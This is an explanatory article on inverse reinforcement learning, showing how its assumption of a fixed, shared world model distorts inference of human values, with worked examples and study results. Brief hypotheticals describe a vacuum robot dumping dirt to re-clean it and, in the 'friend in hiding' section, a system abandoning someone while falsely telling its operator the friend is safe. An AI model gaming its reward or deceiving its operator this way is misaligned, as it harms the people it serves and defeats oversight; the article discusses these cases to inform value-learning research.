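# The fixed world model in inverse reinforcement learning, and what it means for learning human values from observation

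## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it takes as given

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from a record of what it does. It represents what the agent wants as a reward function, which scores situations as better or worse. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first machine-learning methods for solving it. Researchers have since used IRL to study animal behaviour and to teach machines from demonstrations, and some hope to use it to learn what people value.

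To infer a person's goal from an action, an observer must know or assume what the person expects the action to do. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry morning may like umbrellas or may expect rain, and an observer can't tell which from the action alone. Standard IRL methods handle this ambiguity by taking a model of the world as given, assuming that the person plans with that same model, and inferring a reward function that explains the person's actions.

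### Decision processes and noisy choice

The model in question is nearly always a Markov decision process (MDP), a way of writing down a problem in which someone acts repeatedly and each action changes the situation. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
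- a reward function R, which gives a number to each state, or to each state and action together;
- a discount γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps in the future counts for γᵏ times its face value.

"Markov" means that the present state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of what came before. The states, actions and transition function make up the world model, and the reward function represents what the person values. Since the person in an MDP always sees the current state, the model doesn't need to describe perception separately.

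A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. To compare actions one has to look past their immediate reward, and the optimal action value, Q*, does this:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The transition function appears inside the sum, so an action's value depends both on which states it leads to and on how rewarding those states are.

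IRL also needs a behavioural model, a rule that links the reward function to the actions an observer will see. The simplest rule is optimality, on which the person always takes the action with the highest Q*. It is brittle, because a single slip has probability zero under the person's true reward function and rules it out for good. The usual repair is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

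Here β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the best action more consistently. In between, the person often makes mistakes that lose little reward and rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot, which is at least roughly how people behave. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list one further common choice, maximal causal entropy, in which the person balances reward against keeping their actions random. They regard all three models as misspecified for humans, meaning that none can express the true process that produces human behaviour, and that data from real people differ observably from data the models generate.

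### Bayesian inference over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the Boltzmann model into a rule for learning. The learner starts with a prior P(R), its degrees of belief in the candidate reward functions before it has seen anything. It then observes a record D of states and actions, (s₁, a₁) up to (sₙ, aₙ), and updates by Bayes' theorem:

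P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, T) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R, T)

For each candidate reward function, the algorithm solves the MDP with that reward function and the known T, which yields Q*. It uses Q* to compute the probability of each observed action, then multiplies those probabilities together with the candidate's prior probability. After doing this for every candidate, it rescales the results to sum to one.

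T appears in every factor but has no prior, so the learner treats it as known while inferring R. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the typical assumption, that the observer knows the dynamics of the task the person faces. The assumption goes back to the original statement of the problem. As Ramachandran and Amir report it, Russell's 1998 formulation listed three inputs: measurements of the agent's behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. Their MDP version keeps the behaviour and the model but drops the sensory inputs, because an agent in an MDP sees the state directly. Those sensory inputs might have carried some evidence about what the agent knew.

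Multiplying the probabilities together treats each action as a separate piece of evidence, which also requires two assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect reward rather than exploring to learn how things work, and that the person's policy is stationary, meaning it stays the same throughout and does not respond to earlier events.

Even with all this in place, behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, in which an agent keeps returning to a state s₁. Its preferred action there leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The agent may like s₁ itself, or it may like s₂ or s₃ and use s₁ to get there. This problem is called a lack of identifiability, because several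 reward functions would still fit even with unlimited data. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among them, such as preferring a reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. The Bayesian method instead keeps the whole distribution over reward functions and uses the prior to include further knowledge, for instance that most states in most problems have no reward. The explanations involving s₂ and s₃ are possible only because the transition function T connects s₁ to those states, so a different T would allow a different set of explanations.

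### A first example: Alice and the coffee

In an example from Rane and colleagues, Alice wants a cup of coffee and can get one at a bakery or a fast-food place. The version below is simplified, and its numbers are illustrative. Alice makes a single choice of where to walk. She is certain to reach the place she chooses, and the process ends there, so Q* for each walk is the value of its destination. The learner has two hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.5, and uses β = 2, so the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(2 × value).

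| | Value of bakery | Value of fast food | Probability she picks the bakery | Probability she picks fast food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The probabilities come straight from the Boltzmann rule. Under hypothesis 1 the bakery gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 54.6 / 62.0, or 0.88. Now Alice walks to the fast-food place. The posterior for hypothesis 2 is

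(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second visit raises the probability to 0.98 and a third to 0.998, while one visit to each place leaves it at its starting value. How fast it rises depends on β. If the learner had assumed that Alice chose much more carelessly, with β = 0.5, the first visit would have raised the probability only to 0.62.

The learner can act on a posterior while still uncertain about the reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the reward function averaged over the posterior. After one visit, the average value of the bakery is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.12 and the average value of the fast-food place is 1.88, so a learner fetching coffee for Alice should go to the fast-food place.

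Where is the transition function in all this? It is hidden in the remark that each walk takes her to its destination for certain. Suppose instead that the bakery has sold out half the time, that a wasted walk is worth 0, and that Alice and the learner both know these odds. Under hypothesis 1 the walk to the bakery is now worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as the fast-food place, and even a confirmed bakery-lover would choose fast food half the time. Under hypothesis 2 the probability of choosing fast food is 0.95. The same single visit now gives hypothesis 2 a posterior of 0.66, where it was 0.88 before. Nothing about Alice's behaviour has changed. (In the story as Rane and colleagues tell it, Alice is moreover wrong about which doors are locked, and the learner does not know that.)

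### Why infer values at all

The case for applying IRL to human values starts from how hard it is to write values down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that anyone who builds a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. A designer who rewards a vacuum robot for each bit of dirt it cleans up has specified the wrong purpose, since the best policy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where the desiderata are familiar but the exact trade-offs between them are hard to specify. Few drivers could say how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but they make that trade-off every day, so a record of their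 driving ought to reflect it.

A robot can learn what someone values without coming to value it too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot watching people in the morning will infer that they want coffee, but that it shouldn't want coffee for itself. They propose giving the robot one fixed aim, to maximise the human's reward, and having it use what it learns to work out what that aim requires.

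Copying a person's behavior is simpler than inferring their reward function. Much IRL research does serve imitation, and Skalse and Abate note that for this purpose it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function matches the person's real intentions, as long as the copy performs well. The match matters a great deal when the learner has to act in circumstances the person never demonstrated. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018). To borrow an example from Rane and colleagues, an observer who has learned from watching a man at home that he dislikes spinach can predict what he will order in a restaurant, which a record of his movements around his kitchen would not make possible.

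Another reason to infer values rather than imitate behaviour is that imitation can at best equal the person. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* sets the higher aim of learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system can use it to do better for people than they could for themselves. (A utility function scores whole outcomes or histories, while a reward function scores single steps.) If hypothesis 2 is true, Alice still goes to the bakery 12 per cent of the time. A perfect imitator would reproduce those trips, while a value learner would treat them as noise and always bring her the coffee from the fast-food place.

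Whether that counts as an improvement depends on the behavioural model. If the bakery trips are mistakes, the value learner has spared Alice some disappointing coffee. If she likes an occasional change, it has removed something she wanted and recorded the removal as a gain. In the discussion under the essay, its author accepts that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they do. A reader there makes a more basic objection, that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, so there is no complete utility function to find. The author concedes that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the whole framework doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI optimises an expected utility. Standard IRL does not address this objection, because it assumes a single reward function that does not change.

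### Three senses of "fixed world model"

Complaints that IRL takes the world model as fixed can mean at least three things:

1. The person and the learner share one model of the world.
2. The person's model does not change while the learner is observing.
3. The learner's own states and features never change.

Under Sense 1, the shared model, a single transition function describes both what would really happen after each action and what the person expects to happen. Only the person's expectations explain their behaviour. Rane and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. The observer knows that bicycles use the lane. If the observer assumes the pedestrian knows this too and chose to stand there anyway, the natural inference is that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. That inference is wrong if the pedestrian never noticed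 the lane, even though the observer's model of the street is perfectly accurate.

Sense 2, the unchanging person, concerns change over time. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of music service users, who may not know how much they enjoy a genre until they have tried it. If a listener plays jazz every evening for a week and never again, she probably tried it and did not like it. A learner that assumes a stationary policy cannot infer this, because it multiplies the probabilities of her choices, and the product is the same in any order. Seven evenings of jazz at the start of the year count the same as seven scattered across it. In this example, the listener's estimate of how rewarding the music will be changes. Giles and Chan also describe people who get better at demonstrating a task to a robot as they come to understand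 how the robot moves. In that case, the person's transition function changes.

The order of events can reveal a lot about a demonstrator's preferences. In a small example from Giles and Chan, one action usually yields an apple and the other usually yields a banana, with some chance of a swap. When that chance is one half, the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome, so someone who already knows this reveals nothing by choosing. But someone still learning tends to repeat an action that brought the fruit they like and avoid one that brought the other, which reveals their preference. In simulations on a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate reward functions, an observer that treated a learning demonstrator as stationary gave the correct function a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected from guessing, even after 181 demonstrations. The demonstrators were simple programs, so this result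 is little evidence about people. However, the error was worst in the earliest demonstrations, which gives some support to the common practice of letting human demonstrators rehearse before being recorded.

Giles and Chan's improved observer drops Sense 2, but its list of states and its 25 candidates are still fixed from the start. This is Sense 3, the fixed vocabulary. Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as a car's speed. The algorithm learns the weights for features that a person has already chosen. The essay *IRL in General Environments* makes the related complaint that typical algorithms assume a finite set of states and often leave open how raw observations would become a record of human actions.

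Suppose a household robot watches Ben refuse milk in his coffee for a year. Its states record only whether a drink contains milk, and it learns a negative weight on that feature. Then somebody brings home lactose-free milk. Ben might accept it if he was avoiding lactose, but probably not if he dislikes the taste of milk or objects to the dairy industry. The robot can't represent the difference between these reasons. Even if it later acquired separate features for them, the old weight wouldn't show which ones Ben cares about.

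## Where the algorithms hold the world model fixed

Bayesian IRL, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, takes the transition function T as known. Other IRL methods are formulated quite differently, and some don't require a known transition function. Nearly all of them still assume that the person acts on a correct model of the world, though in some this assumption is less obvious.

### Methods that plan with a known model

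Ng and Russell's original method allows for no mistakes. The person takes the best action in every state, and the learner looks for reward functions under which that is so. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition compactly. Relabel the actions so that the person's choice in each state is action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for action 1, with one row per state, let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a, and let R list the reward of each state. The person's policy is optimal exactly when

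(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) · (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state s and every other action a, where I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R works out what each state is worth to someone who goes on following the policy. The bracket in front compares where action 1 leads with where action a leads. Apart from R, everything in the inequality comes from the discount and the transition tables, which the learner must have beforehand.

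Alice's walk for coffee shows how much the inferred rewards depend on those tables. Suppose there are three states (home, bakery and fast-food place) and she stays at whichever shop she reaches. She walks to the fast-food place. If she could have reached either shop, the inequality reduces to R(fast food) ≥ R(bakery). If the bakery is locked and walking there brings her home again, it reduces to R(fast food) ≥ R(home), and her choice gives no information about the bakery's reward.

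Komanduru and Honorio show that for some tables, the only reward function that satisfies all the inequalities is zero everywhere. A learner that gets this result at least has a sign that its model is wrong or that the person is not optimal. The Boltzmann rule removes that sign because it gives every action some probability and so always returns an answer.

Small errors in the tables need not matter. Komanduru and Honorio prove that when a learner estimates the tables from observed trajectories, a variant of the method tolerates errors of up to half the margin by which the person's policy beats the alternatives. Within that limit, the reward function it returns still makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities. Their proof does not depend on why the two sets of tables differ, so it would also cover a person whose beliefs are slightly off. Unlike estimation error, however, the error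 in a person's beliefs may not shrink as the learner gathers more data.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score whole paths instead of single actions. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of the features along it, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely. Where actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula also includes the probability of each transition on the path:

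P(path | θ, T) ≈ exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ, T) × Π T(s, a, s′)

Here θ is the list of weights, f(path) adds up the features, and Z scales the probabilities to sum to one. The learner adjusts θ until the model's predicted feature totals match the totals in the record.

Predicting those totals takes two passes through the model. The backward pass starts from the possible end points and computes how attractive each action looks from each state, which gives the person's action probabilities. The forward pass starts from the initial state and computes where those actions lead. The algorithm uses the same T in both passes, even though the backward pass represents the person's planning and should use the probabilities the person has in mind, while the forward pass represents events and should use the true ones.

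This was reasonable for the data that Ziebart and colleagues had, because taxi drivers know the streets. They fitted the model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with over 300,000 road segments as states. On trips set aside for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's, against 72 per cent for a model that always picks the fastest route. But if a visitor had kept to the main road because she didn't know about a shortcut, the same program would have modelled her as disliking back streets.

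Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later version of this method the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. That version uses a transition function to compute action values, as is usual. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observe that earlier work assumes this function is the true dynamics of the real world, meaning how actions change states.

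Economists independently developed much the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, also within an MDP. Econometricians explain erratic choices differently, by assuming that the person observes part of the state that the analyst can't see and chooses the best action given the whole state. This lets the person and the analyst know different things, but the person always knows more.

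### Methods that do without a known model

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, give the learner a record of states and actions and no transition function. Their assumption about the demonstrator is

V(π) ≥ V* − ε

where V(π) is the value of the demonstrator's policy, V* is the value of the best possible policy, and ε is a small shortfall. Both values refer to the true environment. The learner, in other words, may be ignorant of the dynamics, but the demonstrator may not be.

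The first algorithm estimates action values from successive states in the record, so it uses the states that actually followed an action in place of the ones the person expected. If Alice walks to the bakery five times believing it is open and finds it locked each time, the algorithm infers that she wanted whatever those walks led to. The second algorithm fits the action values directly, without using the next state. That is enough to predict what a person will do. But the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what comes next, so recovering the reward function still requires the transitions. The two algorithms performed better than most of the rivals that knew the dynamics. This is good evidence that a learner can manage without a world model when the demonstrator has an accurate one, but it provides no evidence about demonstrators whose world models are inaccurate.

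Adversarial IRL, which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced, trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that learns to behave like the person. The other is a classifier that learns to tell the person's steps from the policy's. As *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets it out, the classifier gives a step from s to s′ by action a this probability of being the person's:

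D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g estimates the reward, and h accounts for the value a state has only because it is close to something good. The formula contains no transition table, but the policy trains in the real environment, and s′ is the state that actually came next. The classifier therefore compares the person with an agent that has learned how the environment works.

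Adversarial IRL is designed to learn rewards that are "invariant to changing dynamics", meaning that they should still produce good behaviour after the environment changes, for instance when a robot moves from a dry floor to an icy one. This property is unrelated to whether the person understood the original floor, so it does not address the fixed world model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues the same goal by letting the learner choose the dynamics in which the expert demonstrates, because demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can remove the ambiguity about which reward will transfer. This works only if the expert knows about each change, since someone who enters a rearranged maze with the old map in mind will mostly demonstrate behaviour suited to the old layout.

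### False beliefs about a known list of states

Cognitive scientists have a close relative of IRL that they call inverse planning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites work by Baker and colleagues and by Ullman and colleagues that infers a person's goal by reversing the planning process in an MDP. Bayesian theory of mind adds beliefs to this. It uses a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the person receives observations that may reveal the state only in part, and so holds a belief b, a probability for each state. After an action a and an observation o, the belief becomes

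b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where O(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′. The observer then looks for a combination of goals and beliefs that explains the behaviour.

Allowing Alice to have false beliefs is an improvement. If the states include "bakery open" and "bakery locked", she can be 90 per cent sure that the bakery is open when it is locked, and the observer can explain her wasted walk without supposing that she likes locked doors. But she can assign probability only to states on the observer's list, and she updates her beliefs using the observer's transition model T and observation model O. If she was looking for a café above the bakery that never existed, and no state on the list includes such a café, no belief the observer can represent would explain her search.

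*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) relaxes the fixed world model a little more. It assumes that agents know the basic structure of a task but not its parameters, so an agent can be wrong about how the world responds as well as about which state it is in. The agent and the observer still share the structure of the task. The paper demonstrates the method with simulated agents in a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality.

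### People who teach and people who judge

In standard IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the problem into a game, cooperative IRL, in which a human and a robot act together and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes. The players share the rest of the model. Both see the state at every step, and one transition function, T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), gives the combined effect of their actions.

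This arrangement makes the game much easier to solve. Since θ is the only private information, the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game reduces to a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible parameters. In a general cooperative game, the hidden state has to include each player's history of observations, and it would have to include those histories here too if the human had private beliefs about the world.

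The shared model also makes teaching possible. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Say a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51 (the values are illustrative). If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that treats every value of θ as equally likely beforehand, and takes her choice to mean only that she prefers staples, would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, even though they are worth 0.02 less than two staples, provided the robot can infer that she values the two kinds almost equally. But she will think of this only if she knows what the robot can make. If she doesn't, her making two staples means something different, and cooperative IRL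 has no variable for whether she knows.

People can also pass judgement instead of acting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two segments of behaviour, σ¹ and σ², and picks the better one. The learner fits a reward function with the Bradley–Terry rule, which resembles the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options:

P(rater prefers σ¹) = exp(R(σ¹)) / (exp(R(σ¹)) + exp(R(σ²)))

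R(σ) is the total reward over the segment. T does not appear, because the rater does not plan. The method still assumes that the rater knows what happened, because σ stands for both the states in the learner's log and what the rater thinks happened. If a robot drops a cup behind the counter and the rater favors the segment because they believe the cup is in the cupboard, the reward model learns to reward dropping cups.

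Even a rater with accurate beliefs may not convey them. *RENEW* (2026), a method for training world models on human preferences, gives the example of a maze-solving agent whose world model lets it teleport through walls. A rater asked which run does the task better may choose the teleporting run because it reaches the goal sooner, but would reject it if asked which run is more realistic. Raters in RLHF are usually asked about the task, so their answers don't teach the learner that walls are solid.

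Set against the three senses of a fixed world model, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Do person and learner share one model? | Does the person's model stay the same? | Do the learner's states and features stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's constraints | Yes, through the transition tables | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir) | Yes, through T in the likelihood | Yes | Yes |
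| Maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart and colleagues) | Yes, one T for planning and for events | Yes | Yes |
| IRL with unknown dynamics (Tossou and Dimitrakakis) | The learner has no model, but the person acts near-optimally in the true environment | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial IRL | As in the row above | Yes | The inputs do; a neural network can build its own features from them |
| Inverse planning with beliefs | In part: the person can be wrong about the state, or about parameters | Beliefs change, but the rules for changing them do not | Yes |
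| Cooperative IRL (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Yes, and both see the state | Yes, though the human may adapt to the robot | Yes |
| Reward learning from comparisons | Yes, about what happened in each segment | Yes | The inputs do, as in adversarial IRL |

### Whose ontology the values are written in

The right-hand column has the fewest exceptions, and Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has given an account of why that matters. It concerns ontology, the set of things and properties a world model uses to describe the world. A utility function can be defined over histories of the world as the person conceives of them or as the learner does. IRL and inverse planning use the learner's conception, and Taylor argues that they do so by default, because they never distinguish the two ontologies. They model the person as planning in the learner's ontology.

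Taylor finds this psychologically implausible, because people act on preferences about the world as they conceive of it, and preferences stated in terms they have never heard of cannot cause their behaviour. The mismatch shows up when someone acts in a way that would be irrational for anyone using the learner's ontology. In Taylor's example, a person gets a calculation wrong because they don't know quantum physics, which the learner does know. The learner must either conclude that the person's utility function favours the wrong answer or treat the answer as an error.

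The Boltzmann rule was meant to account for mistakes, but it treats them as independent errors, and mistakes that come from a person's ontology repeat. Suppose a man takes leftover antibiotics every time he has a cold. He has one category, germs, and thinks antibiotics kill them. The learner's ontology separates bacteria from viruses, so in its model the pills do nothing for a cold and upset his stomach. Suppose also that, if he only wants to be well, taking the pills is 1 unit worse in this model than not taking them. With β = 2, the probability that he takes them is then 0.12. If he instead likes taking antibiotics, and so prefers the pills by 1 unit, the probability is 0.88. After ten colds, the evidence favours the hypothesis that he likes taking antibiotics by nearly 500 million to one.

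To avoid that conclusion, the learner needs a behavioural model that predicts this mistake. The model would have to include part of his ontology, namely that he lumps bacteria and viruses together and expects one remedy to work on both. Taylor presents this problem as a dilemma. If the behavioural model can explain errors that come from the person's ontology, it must contain that ontology and an account of how the person's goals in it relate to the learner's terms, so the learner has saved no work by ignoring the ontology at the start. If the model cannot explain those errors, the learner infers the wrong values.

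The dilemma is sound, but its first half is a matter of degree. For the man with the cold, correcting one expectation about one kind of pill would be enough, and a route planner may need to know only which streets a driver has heard of. Taylor's argument applies in full to a learner that tries to learn everything a person values, because no one can say in advance which of the person's concepts will matter. One reply to her was that any good model of human mistakes would also cover those arising from a person's ontology, so ontology is not a separate obstacle, and that inferring goals from behaviour may be ill-posed even without this problem. She mostly accepted the first point, but it doesn't help standard IRL, which models mistakes with a single number, β.

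### The friend in hiding

A person can share every concept with the learner and still not know what has happened. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that existing formalizations of IRL miss part of the problem because human preferences are not always about observations. He imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator trusts it. Based on what she observes, the operator may prefer the second option, since she gets the same good news and a more comfortable life, but hardly anyone who knew the facts would prefer it.

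The reward functions above score states, not observations, so a learner can put the reward on the friend's actual safety. This makes the objection less general than it first sounds. But in an MDP the person always sees the state, so each time the operator acts on news of her friend, "the friend is safe" and "the operator has heard that the friend is safe" are true or false together, and the learner cannot tell from her behaviour which of them she cares about. To separate them, the learner needs cases in which she was misinformed and a model that allows for this. RLHF is even more vulnerable, because a rater who saw only the two reports would choose the one with the extra comforts, and the reward model would learn from her choice.

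### What researchers gain by fixing the model

Almost everyone makes the assumption despite these problems, partly because of computing time. Rawat and Rust point out that inference requires solving the MDP over and over, and that each sweep of the simplest solution method takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million operations per sweep. A learner with 25 candidate reward functions has 25 MDPs to solve if it assumes one transition function, and 625 if it considers 25 transition functions the person might have in mind.

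A fixed model also lets researchers predict what people would do if circumstances changed. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated buyers' preferences under Denmark's very high tax on new cars and then computed how the market would behave under other taxes. They could do this because a known model of buyers' circumstances let them separate those circumstances from preferences. The approach can work on a huge scale where people understand their surroundings well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

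The main benefit of fixing the world model, though, is that it gives the problem a usable answer. Reward functions are hard to identify even when T is known. When the person's expectations are also unknown, a strange choice can always be explained by a strange belief. Reddy and colleagues encountered a version of this problem even though they gave their learner the reward function and had it infer only the beliefs. With data from a single task, the learner could explain the person's actions by attributing to her the belief that every action would lead straight to the best possible next state. They addressed this by using several tasks with known rewards and favouring beliefs close to the real dynamics. Their algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they report that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn. The method therefore depends on knowing what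 people want in at least some tasks, which is what IRL is supposed to discover.

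## How inference goes wrong when the person sees the world differently

Suppose that Alice prefers the bakery, as in hypothesis 1. In Rane and colleagues' full story, the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building with an unlocked door. Alice thinks the door is locked, so she believes she can reach only the fast-food place, and she goes there three mornings in a row.

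The door is unlocked, and the learner assumes that Alice knows this. It therefore treats her walk as a free choice between two shops and updates just as it did before. After the third visit, it assigns 99.8 per cent probability to hypothesis 2, that she prefers fast food. Hypothesis 2 is false, but more data makes the learner more confident in it, because each visit multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7.4.

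Three visits to the fast food restaurant should have changed the observer's estimate of Alice's preference very little. Suppose Alice expects a walk towards the bakery to end at a locked door, which is worth 0 to her. With β = 2, she then chooses fast food with probability 0.88 if she prefers the bakery and 0.98 if she prefers fast food. After three visits, an observer who knew what she believed would raise the probability that she prefers fast food from 0.5 to only 0.58.

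The learner can't discover its mistake by checking how well it predicts her on these walks. The true explanation, that she likes the bakery but thinks she can't get in, gives each fast-food visit a probability of 0.88, and so does the false explanation, that she prefers fast food. The exact match is a coincidence, but any two explanations under which she goes to the fast-food place most mornings will be hard to tell apart. Their predictions differ clearly only when something changes, for instance when the bakery opens an entrance on the street.

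Even then the learner recovers slowly. Since it assumes Alice's policy never changes, one bakery visit cancels one fast-food visit. If she bought fast-food coffee for 100 days before finding the new entrance, the learner needs 100 bakery visits just to get back to 0.5. In the meantime it brings her fast-food coffee, even though it could walk through the unlocked door and fetch the coffee she likes.

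### Simulated walkers and human judges

Rane and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulated mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal, and three-by-three blocks that represent buildings. Some squares in the blocks are passable "notches", which look only slightly different from the solid squares. Each simulated walker either knows about the notches or treats every block as a wall, and prefers either the pink or the yellow goal. The four resulting walkers each walked through three mazes.

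Inference is hard when the walker prefers pink but doesn't know about notches. This walker could reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes and settled for yellow in the other two. A standard learner, which inferred only the reward function, confidently concluded that the walker preferred yellow. A learner that also inferred whether the walker knew about notches correctly judged that pink was the more likely preference. When the walkers understood notches, the two learners performed about equally well.

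The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the same paths and asked two true-or-false questions about each walker: whether the walker realised that notches were passable, and whether they preferred pink to yellow.

| Walker | Participants who inferred the preference correctly |
|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't know about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
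| Doesn't know about notches, prefers pink | 70% |

People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with those of the learner that considered the walker's knowledge, and at 0.76 with those of the standard learner. The correlations cover only four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The 70 per cent figure is more informative, because a judge who only counted visits would have got that case wrong.

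However, the instructions told participants that each person picks their preferred goal if they think it is accessible, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once somebody has pointed it out, but not how often they would think of it themselves. Even with the hint, 30 per cent missed it. The successful learner had similar help, since its designers had built in the one false belief that mattered. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings contain countless more features and that a hard-coded list like theirs wouldn't be enough there.

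### Wrong assumptions about information and actions

Cases like Alice's are common. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and a shopper who overlooks a cheaper product, which leads a recommender system to infer a preference for expensive ones. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecification in IRL, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes this person knew the opening hours, it has to infer another motive, such as wanting a walk. They also describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. This person may believe the drug works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about what they value.

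The learner can also underestimate what a person knows. If a driver leaves the motorway early every Friday to avoid roadworks, a learner that has no data on the roadworks may infer that the driver is irrational or prefers country lanes.

Forgetting is harder to represent. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner that watches someone's key presses and sees them repeatedly reset their password. A partially observable model allows for things the person has never seen, but a person who updates by Bayes' theorem doesn't forget a password. The learner might therefore infer that the person intends to keep resetting it.

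Other errors concern what the person is able to do. If the learner's model includes an action that the person can't take, the learner may infer that she strongly wants to avoid it. A neighbour who always takes the bus may seem to hate driving when she has no licence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of available choices can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference. Alice's mistake could equally be described this way, because she doesn't think going to the bakery is an option.

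Even identifying an action requires some theory of the person's mind. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what happened in his mind beforehand, which a video doesn't show. A program that labels actions in videos will decide whether to count the blow as a deliberate action before IRL begins.

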